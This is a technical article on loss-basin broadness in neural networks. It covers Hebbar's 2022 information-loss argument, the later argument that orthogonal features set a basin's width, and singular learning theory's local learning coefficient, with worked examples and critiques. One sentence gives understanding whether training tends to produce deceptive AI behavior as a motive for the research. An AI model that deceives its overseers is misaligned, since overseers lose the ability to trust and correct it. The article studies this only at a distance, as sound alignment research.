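# Basin broadness and the loss landscape as a guide to what a neural network computes

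## Loss basins and Hebbar's argument from lost information (to mid-2022)

Basin broadness is the size of the region, or basin, around a trained neural network's parameters in which the network still fits its training data about equally well. In 2022 a few researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, argued that this size depends on what the network computes. If so, the geometry around a trained network is evidence about its inner workings. Vivek Hebbar made one version of this argument that May, attributing broad basins to information lost between a network's input and its output.

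A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and its parameters are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on the training data. With N parameters, every possible setting of the network is a point in an N-dimensional space, and the loss gives each point a height, forming the loss landscape. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes many small downhill steps on this landscape and computes each from a few training examples. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss, and its basin is the region around it where the loss stays below a chosen threshold T.

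The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so the shape of the basin around it depends mainly on curvature. This curvature is described by the Hessian, the N × N matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The loss rises steeply in directions with large eigenvalues. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero are called flat, although the loss may still rise along them through higher-order terms.

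### Why width mattered

A large network can fit the same training data in many ways, and the resulting networks may behave differently on new inputs. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, explained why flatness is worth studying in a comment on Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022). If SGD tends to land in flatter basins because they are bigger, then understanding flatness better might show what kinds of behavior SGD tends to produce, including deceptive behavior. Shah had seen some evidence for the premise but did not find it conclusive.

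The hope combines two claims, which Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) distinguish in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. The flat minima hypothesis is that a network will generalize better (do better on inputs it has not seen) if its loss stays low when its parameters are disturbed. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, trace this idea back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. The volume hypothesis is that gradient descent favors minima that occupy a lot of parameter space. In a network with N parameters, a minimum twice as wide in every direction has 2^N times the volume, so with many thousands of parameters a small difference in width could outweigh almost any other influence on which minimum training finds.

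Neither claim has held up fully in later tests. Fan and colleagues trained networks on small and large portions of the same dataset, then measured every network's basin in the loss landscape of the small portion. The networks trained on more data sat in much smaller basins there and generalized far better. So some sharp minima generalize well, but training on little data seldom reaches them. The results on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit the volume hypothesis and contradict the flat minima hypothesis. On two smaller tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, training did not find the largest basins.

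Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, asked how well a typical network generalizes if it fits the training data perfectly but wasn't found by gradient descent. They used networks with binary weights, for which they could estimate how many weight settings reach each level of test accuracy. With 30 MNIST training images, the typical perfect fit of their basic network scored 28.5% on new images, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the typical fit scored 75.0% and gradient descent 88.5%. Volume alone therefore explains a good deal of generalization when data are plentiful but rather little when they are scarce, at least in networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights.

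Training also tends to avoid narrow basins for a reason unrelated to what the network computes. Along a direction with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η turns a displacement x from the minimum into (1 − ηλ)x. If λ exceeds 2/η, the displacement grows and training cannot settle at the minimum. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review of the field, gradient descent on the full dataset moves toward sharper regions until the largest curvature reaches this limit. The noise in SGD, which comes from using a few examples at a time, pushes the network from sharp minima toward flatter ones.

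### Putting a number on width

Hebbar's primer *Hessian and Basin volume* (2022) gives the simplest formula for the size of a basin. Suppose the loss at the minimum is zero and all the eigenvalues are positive. At distance x along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the loss is about ½λx². It reaches the threshold T at x = √(2T/λ). The basin is then an ellipsoid with one such radius per direction, and its volume is

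V = B × (2T)^(N/2) / √det(H)

where B is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions and det(H), the determinant of the Hessian, is the product of the eigenvalues.

With two parameters, T = 0.02, and curvatures of 4 and 1, the basin's radii are 0.1 and 0.2, and its area is π × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.063. If the second curvature falls to 0.01, the second radius grows to 2 and the area to about 0.63, ten times as much. Small eigenvalues contribute most to the area, which is why Hebbar objected to the common habit of measuring flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. Here the trace falls only from 5 to 4.01.

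If a curvature is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and the area becomes infinite. One reader of the primer thought such a basin should have zero volume, since its floor has fewer dimensions than the space around it. Hebbar answered that if the network has a third parameter, x₃, the loss x₁² + x₂² is still a function of x₃. The basin is therefore infinitely thick in the x₃ direction. Hebbar noted that the Hessian of a real network almost always has eigenvalues at or near zero.

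The fix is to add a positive constant to every eigenvalue before multiplying them. Hebbar built this constant from two parts. One is the strength of weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, which does add curvature in every direction. The other shrinks as the spread of the random starting parameters grows, and is a proxy for the limited distance the parameters move during training. Adding 0.01 to the curvatures 4 and 0 gives an area of 0.63 again, while adding 0.0001 gives 6.3. The result is finite but depends heavily on the constant, and each additional flat direction increases that dependence.

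Curvature has another weakness as a guide to what a network computes. Multiplying one layer's weights by some factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the curvature, a point Fan and colleagues recall from work by Dinh and others in 2017. For example, suppose the network f(x) = vwx is trained to output 1 on the input 1 with loss (vw − 1)². The settings w = 1, v = 1 and w = 10, v = 0.1 compute the same function, but the steepest curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Any inference from basin width to computation therefore has to account for this rescaling.

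### From dependent gradients to flat directions

Hebbar's May argument concerns the number of flat directions, not the steepness of the others. If a network has N parameters and outputs a single number, requiring a particular output on one training example puts one equation on the parameters, which generally reduces the dimension of the set of allowed settings by one. With k examples, where k is smaller than N, N − k dimensions generally remain. Hebbar called the remaining surface a behavior manifold because all the networks on it give identical outputs on the training data, though not necessarily on other inputs. If those outputs are all correct, the whole surface has zero loss.

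Shah illustrated this with a linear model, which multiplies each input coordinate by a parameter and adds up the results. With three parameters and the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the data fix the first two parameters and leave the third free. If the second input is instead (2, 0, 0) and its label is twice the first label, its equation repeats the first and adds no constraint. Two parameters are then free, so the solution set has two dimensions instead of one.

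In a network that is not linear, the same reasoning works in the neighborhood of a given point, with gradients in place of inputs. Hebbar defined the behavioral gradient for an input xᵢ as gᵢ = ∇θ f(θ, xᵢ), the list of derivatives of the output on that input with respect to every parameter. The matrix G has these k gradients as its columns, and its rank is the number of dimensions they span. A small move along the behavior manifold changes no training output, so its direction must be perpendicular to every gᵢ. The directions perpendicular to all of them form a space of N − rank(G) dimensions, and therefore

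dim(manifold) ≤ N − rank(G).

A manifold of more than N − k dimensions is possible only where the gradients are linearly dependent.

For squared loss, the sum of (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the examples, the Hessian is 2GGᵀ plus a term in which each error f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ multiplies the second derivatives of the output. At a minimum with zero error, this term vanishes and the Hessian is 2GGᵀ, which has the same rank as G. The flat directions are therefore exactly those orthogonal to every behavioral gradient.

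Hebbar had stated that the ranks are equal at any local minimum. After Spencer Becker-Kahn questioned this step in the comments, Hebbar made the claim firmly only for minima with zero error. The equality can fail at other minima. For example, a one-parameter network f(θ) = θ² with the unreachable target −1 has its minimum at θ = 0, where the gradient of the output is zero and G has rank 0. But the loss (θ² + 1)² has curvature 4 there, so its Hessian has rank 1.

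The inequality also runs in one direction only. Low rank permits a large solution set without guaranteeing one. Let f(θ) = θ³ with target 0. At θ = 0 the derivative is zero, G has rank 0, and the bound allows a one-dimensional set of solutions. The actual set is the single point 0. The loss θ⁶ has no curvature at that point and still rises on both sides, passing T = 0.02 at a distance of about 0.52. Such a basin is wide but finite, and no count of zero eigenvalues can tell it from an endless one. (The local learning coefficient, a quantity that alignment researchers took up later, does distinguish them.)

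Becker-Kahn also objected more broadly that the central result was the submersion theorem, a standard fact of differential geometry. Because the theorem holds for smooth functions in general, Becker-Kahn thought it would be surprising if it led to a real discovery about deep learning. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only preparation, and that the substantive question was why a network's gradients become dependent.

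### What "information loss" meant

The proposed cause was that some layer gives identical activations (the numbers it passes on) for several different inputs. From that layer onward, the network performs the same computation on all of them, so the derivatives with respect to all later parameters are identical. The behavioral gradients for these inputs can differ only in their entries for earlier parameters.

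If p parameters come before the layer and m inputs merge there, the m gradients can differ only in the p entries for those parameters. Their differences from the first gradient therefore span at most p dimensions, and the gradients themselves span at most p + 1, so they must be linearly dependent once m exceeds p + 1. Hebbar's post required only that m exceed p, which is not quite enough. With p = 1 and m = 2, for example, the gradients (1, 1) and (2, 1) agree in their last entry but are independent.

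In practice, dependence can arise well before that count requires it, because of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. When a ReLU outputs zero, small changes to the weights feeding it usually have no effect, so the gradient entries for those weights are zero. An example is the four-parameter network f(x) = v·ReLU(wx + b) + c, with w = 1, b = 0, v = 1 and c = 0, trained on the inputs −2, −1 and 1 with correct outputs 0, 0 and 1. The ReLU outputs zero for both negative inputs. Their gradients, in the order w, b, v, c, are both (0, 0, 0, 1), while the gradient for the input 1 is (1, 1, 1, 1). G therefore has rank 2 despite the three examples, and the Hessian has curvatures of about 9.5, 2.5, 0 and 0. The solution set itself is also larger than usual here. Near this point, any parameters with c = 0 and v(w + b) = 1 fit the data, which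 leaves two free dimensions instead of the one given by N − k.

The term "information loss" drew doubts at once. A commenter on the post argued that if some data points impose no new constraint, the data are redundant and nothing has been lost. Shah agreed that the term was "kinda sketchy" as a description and would have picked another. Becker-Kahn raised a more serious objection. Merged activations do tend to produce a low-rank G, but G can be low-rank without them, and if lost information is defined loosely enough to cover every case, the claim only restates that G is low-rank. Hebbar replied by asking what else could plausibly cause a low-rank G.

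Symmetry can make directions in parameter space flat even when the network's first layer loses no information. A two-layer linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 420 parameters. Its first layer can be invertible, so that no two inputs merge. Yet its behavioral gradients depend linearly on the input, so they span at most 20 dimensions, even with 100 training examples. The other 400 directions are flat because the second layer can undo a transformation of the first. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, found that such symmetries survive approximately when ReLUs replace the linear units, and that the formerly flat directions become only slightly curved. They also examined a ReLU network with 410,880 parameters trained on CIFAR-10. In the linear network they used for comparison, 383,232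 directions were flat or nearly flat because of the architecture, and another 26,748 because the inputs varied little along some directions. The trained network's small-eigenvalue directions lay almost entirely within this combined set. Most of the flatness in a network of this kind therefore comes from its architecture and doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

Hebbar's count also works only when there are more parameters than data constraints. Many networks train on far more examples than they have parameters, and N − k is then negative and doesn't measure the size of the solution set. Hebbar later agreed that the post should have stated this restriction at the start, and conceded that the post as a whole had not held up well. Hebbar no longer thought that the exact claim about rank mattered for practical networks, and thought that an approximate version, with a small determinant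 in place of a low rank, could probably be salvaged but might not be worth much.

Two inputs with behavioral gradients of length 1 can illustrate the approximate version. If the gradients are perpendicular, the Hessian has curvatures 2 and 2 in the plane they span, and with T = 0.02 the basin's cross-section there has an area of 0.063. If the network treats the inputs almost alike and the gradients are 0.1 radians apart, the curvatures are about 4 and 0.01 and the area is 0.63. The Hessian's rank is 2 in both cases, so only the volume reflects that the network barely distinguishes the inputs in the second case.

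### Tests on very small networks

If solution sets of higher dimension have larger basins of attraction, training should usually end in one of them. Hebbar tested this on networks of about 20 parameters with 4 data points and found that the dimension of the manifold was a poor predictor of which solution training would reach. The simplicity of the network's circuit, which Hebbar had at first thought caused flat basins, was a poor predictor too. Further runs on tiny datasets also counted against the theory, because networks with more surplus parameters ended training less often at a solution with an unusually low-rank Hessian. Hebbar guessed that the less flat basins become more numerous as networks grow, but admitted in the post to being confused on the point.

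Gillen, Fowler and Larsen (2022), in *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, ran a cleaner version during an eight-day research sprint. They started from the related intuition that a network storing its training data in fewer parameters leaves more parameters free to vary. Their task was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and so has only four data points. They trained networks of several widths, 150 times each from different random starting points, and counted the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of every run. They expected most runs to finish with the largest number compatible with fitting the data. Instead, the counts were spread fairly symmetrically around a value a little below that maximum, and wider networks reached the maximum less often.

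They offered several explanations, and the number of basins seems the most natural. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives the same function at a different point in parameter space, so a solution can recur in many places. If the slightly less flat solutions have more such copies, training can reach them from more starting points in total, even though it is less likely to reach any single copy. Hebbar had also named the number of manifolds as the most important thing the May post left out.

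A toy landscape in the XOR post shows a gap in the prediction, because the dimension of a basin's floor does not determine how much of the surrounding space leads to it under gradient descent. For the loss f(x, y) = x², the minima form only a line, but descent from anywhere in the plane ends on that line.

Lucius Bushnaq replied to Gillen and colleagues that the steepness of a basin's walls matters as well as the flatness of its floor. A narrow cylindrical hole is harder to fall into than a wide sloping one, even if the wide one narrows to a single point at the bottom. The volume formula gives the same result. With T = 0.02 and 0.01 added to every eigenvalue, a basin with curvatures 400 and 0 has an area of about 0.063, while one with curvatures 1 and 1, and so no flat direction, has about twice that. Bushnaq asked whether the flattest minima in the XOR runs had unusually large eigenvalues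 in their remaining directions, which the experiment had not recorded. That August, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) related the sizes of those remaining eigenvalues to the features a network computes.

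## The August 2022 argument that features set the width of a basin

Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq came to basins while looking for a way to measure modularity, the extent to which a network divides into parts that work mostly separately. Their project began in 2022 at AI Safety Camp, a research program, with the alignment researcher John Wentworth as mentor. According to the page for their series of posts, *Selection Theorems*, it continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). They distrusted measures that group neurons by the weights between them, because a connection with a large weight may carry little signal. For a better measure, they needed to define what counts as one computation and when two computations are independent. Bushnaq wrote in the comments that the team had been searching for such a definition for a while, and that the mathematics of basins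 seemed to point toward one.

### From curvature to inner products

The derivation by McDougall and colleagues starts with a network that has a single output f(x, θ) and fits its training data perfectly at the parameters θ̂. The loss is a sum over the training inputs,

L(θ) = Σₓ ℓ(f(x, θ), y(x)),

where y(x) is the correct output and ℓ is the loss on one example. The slope of L is zero at θ̂, so a small change δ in the parameters raises the loss by about

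L(θ̂ + δ) − L(θ̂) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian. (The post omits the ½, which makes no difference to the argument.) Applying the chain rule twice gives the entry of H for parameters j and k:

H_jk = Σₓ [ℓ″ (∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ) + ℓ′ ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂θₖ].

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. As in Hebbar's argument, the second term vanishes at a perfect fit, because ℓ′ is then zero for each x. If ℓ is half the squared error, ℓ″ is 1 for every example, which leaves

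H_jk = Σₓ φⱼ(x) φₖ(x), where φⱼ(x) = ∂f(x, θ̂)/∂θⱼ.

McDougall and colleagues called the functions φⱼ the features of the network. The sum is their L2 inner product, which treats functions as vectors. The inner product of a feature with itself is its squared length, and two features are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. (The post has "norm" here instead of "inner product", a slip that the commenter Matthias G. Mayer pointed out.)

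This is the matrix GGᵀ from Hebbar's argument. Hebbar studied the columns of G, which are the behavioral gradients and correspond to training inputs. The August post concerns the rows, which correspond to parameters.

The eigenvectors of H give the connection to width. Let v be an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, and use its entries as coefficients to combine the features into one function, ψ(x) = Σⱼ vⱼφⱼ(x). Then

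λ = Σₓ ψ(x)²,

so the curvature along v is the squared length of ψ. Combinations from different eigenvectors are orthogonal to each other. A long combination makes the loss rise steeply, and one that is zero on all the training data leaves a flat direction. For a given number of parameters, a network with more independent features, or larger ones, therefore has a narrower basin. Redundant features make the basin wider because some of their combinations cancel.

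McDougall and colleagues proposed an extension of Hebbar's argument about lost information. Features that all depend on the same part of the input are more likely to be redundant than features that depend on separate parts, which tend to be independent of one another. A network that discards much of its input should therefore have more flat directions.

### The cosine example

Their example is the function

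f(x) = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x),

whose features are 1, x and cos(x). Suppose the training inputs are −π, 0 and π, and the loss is half the summed squared error. On these inputs cos(x) equals −1, 1 and −1. The feature x is orthogonal to the other two and has squared length 2π², or about 19.7. The constant and the cosine each have squared length 3, but their inner product is −1, so they are not orthogonal. Their sum and difference are. Divided by √2 to keep the coefficient vector at length 1, these have squared lengths 2 and 4. The three curvatures are therefore 2, 4 and 19.7, and the basin is bounded in every direction.

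With the inputs −2π, 0 and 2π, the cosine always equals 1, so it is indistinguishable from the constant feature on these data. The curvatures become 0, 6 and about 79.0. The flat direction is the one that raises Θ₀ and lowers Θ₂ by the same amount, which leaves all three outputs unchanged. At x = π, however, raising Θ₀ by 0.5 and lowering Θ₂ by 0.5 increases the output by 1, so the redundancy comes from the choice of inputs and not from the formula.

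Hebbar's rank argument also identifies the flat direction here, since the three behavioral gradients span only two dimensions. But it doesn't explain why the other two curvatures are 6 and 79.0, and it fails when the redundancy is only approximate. If the inputs are −6, 0 and 6, the cosine equals about 0.96, 1 and 0.96. The cosine now differs slightly from the constant, so G has full rank and there is no flat direction to count. The curvatures are about 0.0005, 5.8 and 72. With the loss threshold T = 0.02 used earlier, the basin extends about 8.6 units along its widest direction and 0.024 along its narrowest, and its volume is about 26 times that of the basin for −π, 0 and π. Hebbar's approximate version of the argument would also identify this nearly flat direction. The August post adds that the small eigenvalue comes from two features that nearly coincide on the training data.

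### Are the derivatives features?

Spencer Becker-Kahn, commenting as carboniferous_umbraculum, asked whether the post had simply defined "feature" to mean an entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Bushnaq replied that the post used "feature" as the interpretability researcher Chris Olah does, to mean a function from the network's input to the activation of a neuron or of a linear combination of neurons.

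The two definitions agree for the weights of the last layer. If the output is a weighted sum of activations, its derivative with respect to one weight is the activation that weight multiplies. The definitions differ in earlier layers, where the derivative also contains the weights and activation functions that follow. Bushnaq answered that the behavioral gradient describes the network as if it were one big linear layer, which is a good approximation for very small parameter changes. In this description, each earlier feature appears in the form in which it affects the output.

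Becker-Kahn also thought the cosine example was contrived because it is linear in its parameters. Its derivatives therefore do not depend on Θ, whereas those of a real network generally do. Bushnaq pointed out that the derivatives are taken at one particular setting of the parameters, and that if many layers built an approximation to cos(x) for the last layer to use, cos(x) would still appear in the gradient. This is true of the derivative with respect to the last layer's weight, but the parameters that produce the approximation have their own derivatives, which add rows to G that need not resemble anything a person would call a feature.

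*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts the two uses of "feature" in an appendix. Interpretability researchers use the word for parts of a network that match human concepts, mostly without defining it precisely, while deep learning theorists define features through the Jacobian, which is exact but hard to interpret. In *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, tailcalled, who had commented on the August post, judged from toy cases that the Jacobian is close to the activations but not identical to them. One place they differ is a softmax, a component that turns numbers into proportions. When one proportion is nearly 1, almost no gradient passes through the softmax, even though it may matter a good deal to the computation.

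Experiments can partly settle whether the derivatives pick out meaningful features. In the comments on the August post, tailcalled suggested measuring how strongly an input shows a feature by ψ(x), the inner product of v with the behavioral gradient. Bushnaq agreed that this works near a perfect fit. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) studied effectively the same quantity. The empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table of inner products between the behavioral gradients of different inputs. For a network with one output, it is GᵀG, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as GGᵀ, and its eigenvectors list the values of ψ on the data, up to scale.

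Lin trained a small network to add two numbers a and b modulo 29. Researchers already knew the algorithm such a network learns, which represents the numbers by sines and cosines. The leading eigenvectors fell into two groups of 56. The first group's overlap with the sines and cosines for a was 27.54 out of a possible 28, and the second group's overlap with those for a + b was 26.53. Random vectors scored about 1.8. The first match was present before training, so it reflects the architecture and the data more than anything learned. The second grew during training, fastest around the time the network began to generalize. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, the leading eigenvectors also matched grammatical features better than the same number of principal components of the activations.

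These results make the post's use of "feature" more defensible than it looked in 2022. But in the arithmetic network, Lin compared whole groups of eigenvectors with families of waves, so the match does not show that each orthogonal combination corresponds to one wave.

### Other losses and imperfect fits

Most networks have many outputs, so the simple formula needs a correction. Becker-Kahn noted that the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs then form a matrix C for each example, which sits between the two Jacobians in H = Σₓ JᵀCJ. Bushnaq asked whether any loss in practical use has cross terms, the off-diagonal entries of C. Without them, C would only weight some outputs more than others. Becker-Kahn then agreed that the point was less important than it had first seemed.

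But cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, does have cross terms. It penalizes a network for giving the correct answer a low probability. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the matrix for this loss as C = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of predicted probabilities. For p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the diagonal entries are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and the cross terms between the first answer and the others are −0.08. Because C has no negative eigenvalues, JᵀCJ is still a table of inner products, so the post's reasoning holds in a modified form. But the inner products are now weighted by the network's predictions, so features that are orthogonal in the plain L2 sense may not be orthogonal in the sense that determines the basin's width.

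The assumption of a perfect fit is a bigger problem. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the correct answer has probability 1, which requires infinitely large outputs. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) examined VGG-16, an image classifier, after it had reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a loss of about 0.001. The Hessian still had an eigenvalue of −0.004 or lower. A matrix of inner products cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so the term the derivation drops was still contributing. McDougall and colleagues said in a footnote that they were unsure what happens when this term remains.

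Training longer does not solve the problem either. Let ε be the total probability that the network gives to wrong answers on some example. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) proves that the example's whole contribution to the Hessian shrinks to zero with ε, provided the derivatives of the outputs stay bounded. The bounds on the kept and dropped terms are both proportional to ε, so they do not guarantee that the dropped term becomes negligible compared with the kept one. As the fit approaches perfection, every curvature goes to zero, whatever the features are. The derivation is exact for squared error at zero loss, but at best approximate for cross-entropy.

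### How much calculus can reveal

Becker-Kahn objected that the mathematics in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* holds for smooth functions in general, and the same objection applied equally to the August post. A substantial result about networks would have to use something specific to them, such as random initialization, gradient descent or the arrangement of layers.

The cosine example supports this because it is an ordinary linear regression on three variables, and statisticians have long known that a regression cannot determine separate coefficients for two variables that have the same values throughout the data. The observation can still be useful for networks, but any discovery has to come from finding out which features a trained network has and why some are redundant.

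Bushnaq called the mathematics "just a suggestive hint", not proof, that L2 inner products were the right way to define independent computations. One stated motive for the work was the hope of eventually predicting which goals an advanced AI system would develop. When a commenter asked whether the work could be relevant to aligning such a system's values with human ones, Bushnaq answered that it was far from supporting concrete claims about what training selects for, let alone about goals.

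### Number and size under rescaling

The rescaling of layers described earlier, which changes curvature but not the function, counts against the half of the post's title that concerns feature size. For f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x) with positive inputs, the features are w₂x and w₁x. They are x and x at the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), and 0.1x and 10x at the equivalent weights (10, 0.1). Each pair contains one independent feature and leaves one flat direction, but the pair's combined squared length rises from 2Σx² at (1, 1) to 100.01Σx² at (10, 0.1).

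Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the general objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Rescaling by a factor α turns the Hessian H into DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α and α. Since D is invertible, the rank and the number of independent features stay the same, though their sizes change. A suitable α can make the largest curvature at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily large.

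Dinh and colleagues also proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around a minimum has infinite volume unless one of the layers is all zeros. In the two-weight example, this region is a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip gets thinner as it runs outward but never ends, and its area is infinite. Both settings lie in this strip, so they are in the same basin, and the difference in curvature reflects only how thick the strip is at each point.

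A penalty on large weights would make the comparison less arbitrary, because along the curve, w₁² + w₂² is smallest where the two weights are equal. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but not required in a sharpness measure, because a measure can have it and still change under other adjustments that preserve the function.

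### Orthogonal features within a layer

McDougall and colleagues did not expect the second-order picture to describe deep networks in general. Under larger parameter changes, features in different layers no longer combine linearly, and one cannot treat them all as a single set of vectors. The researchers proposed analyzing each layer separately. Their method sums a(x)a(x)ᵀ over the training inputs, where a(x) is the layer's vector of activations for input x. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are orthogonal combinations of neurons. Doing the same for the next layer lets one rewrite the weights between the two layers in terms of these combinations. The procedure is principal component analysis without subtracting the mean.

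Within a layer, the dispute over the word "feature" largely disappears. A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of activations, and the derivative of that sum with respect to the weights is the vector of activations. Bushnaq made this point when the commenter Garrett Baker asked how taking a gradient could amount to a change of basis.

The hope was that the new basis would remove cancellations. Suppose two neurons have activations a₁ and a₂ with squared length 1 and inner product 0.5, and the next layer gives them weights of 5 and −5. Both connections look strong, but the part the activations share cancels. The orthogonal combinations are (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2, and the weights on them are 0 and about 7.1, which makes it clear that the next layer uses only the difference. If this worked throughout a network, the weights would indicate how much each layer relies on each independent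 feature of the layer before, which is the kind of information needed to measure modularity.

Rescaling also affects this basis. If the first neuron's activation becomes ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller, the network computes the same function. But the leading combination changes from an equal mixture of both neurons to almost entirely the first, so rescaling can change which features the method identifies as well as their sizes. Such problems still matter for interpretability. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites the construction by Dinh and colleagues as a close precedent for its own invariance criterion.

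Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. If this is because the neuron is the wrong unit, polysemanticity might mostly disappear in the new basis, and each orthogonal feature might represent one understandable thing. McDougall and colleagues planned to test this on small networks, and later experiments applied related bases to language models. The prediction assumes that a layer represents no more concepts than it has neurons. A layer of n neurons has at most n orthogonal features, so no orthogonal basis can give more than n concepts a separate direction each.

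## Where curvature fails, and the turn to singular learning theory (2022 to 2026)

Curvature describes a basin well only where the loss rises like a parabola. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at w = 0, so their Hessians there are the same. But with a loss threshold of 0.0001, the basin of w⁴ is 0.2 wide and that of w⁶ is about 0.43 wide, compared with 0.02 for w². Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing long before the 2022 posts, compares such basins by how fast they shrink as the threshold falls.

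### The local learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above the loss at the minimum. The loss here is the population loss, the average over all the data the source could produce and not only the training set. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithmic factor disappears. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost as well as the minimum.

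For the loss w^(2k), the region with loss below ε extends to |w| = ε^(1/(2k)), so λ = 1/(2k). This gives 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶. A loss that is flat everywhere has λ = 0, so the LLC distinguishes it from the loss θ⁶ in the earlier example, f(θ) = θ³.

The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ is quadratic in w₁ and quartic in w₂. The region where the loss is below ε extends about ε^(1/2) along w₁ and ε^(1/4) along w₂, so its area is proportional to ε^(3/4) and λ = 3/4. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, so 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters, which is 1.5 here. The Hessian at the minimum has rank 1, which does not count the contribution of w₂.

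The two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x has loss w₁²w₂² when the correct output for the input 1 is 0. The loss is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin, where the Hessian is zero. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is exactly 4√ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the origin. Elsewhere on the axes, λ is also 1/2 but m is 1. The origin therefore has more low-loss area around it than any other point on the axes, but only by a logarithmic factor, which is a much smaller difference than the drop in Hessian rank from 1 to 0 would suggest.

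In general, half the Hessian's rank is a lower bound on λ. If the rank is r, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss near the minimum into r squares plus a function of the other coordinates. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, and the rest contributes zero or more. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves that λ is exactly half the rank of the output derivatives if that rank stays constant near the point. Hebbar's count of flat directions is then as good as the LLC. The count fails for θ³ because the rank is 0 at the minimum and 1 everywhere around it.

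The LLC also avoids the rescaling objection, because a smooth, invertible change of parameters stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which can alter c but not the exponent. The two equivalent settings of f(x) = vwx with steepest curvatures of 4 and about 200 both have λ = 1/2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. In such a network for adding numbers modulo 29, each hidden unit has 87 weights, which can be changed together in one way that rescales the unit without changing its output. For a typical solution in a network that is not too wide, each unit therefore adds 43 to λ instead of 43.5.

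### Accuracy against degeneracy

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and revises these probabilities as examples arrive. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. After n examples, the probability of a region around a minimum is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n + smaller terms,

and L is the average training loss at the minimum. The quantity F is the region's free energy. Since n grows faster than log n, a Bayesian learner first favors degenerate solutions and later accepts less degenerate ones if they fit better.

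Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ lower by 5. After 1,000 examples, its higher loss adds 10 to F and its lower λ subtracts about 35, so this more degenerate solution is far more probable. After 10,000 examples the figures are 100 and 46, so the solution with the lower loss is more probable. The switch happens at about 4,200 examples, and Watanabe's school calls such a switch a phase transition. The coefficient λ also affects generalization, because the expected error of the Bayesian learner's averaged predictions exceeds the lowest possible error by about λ/n.

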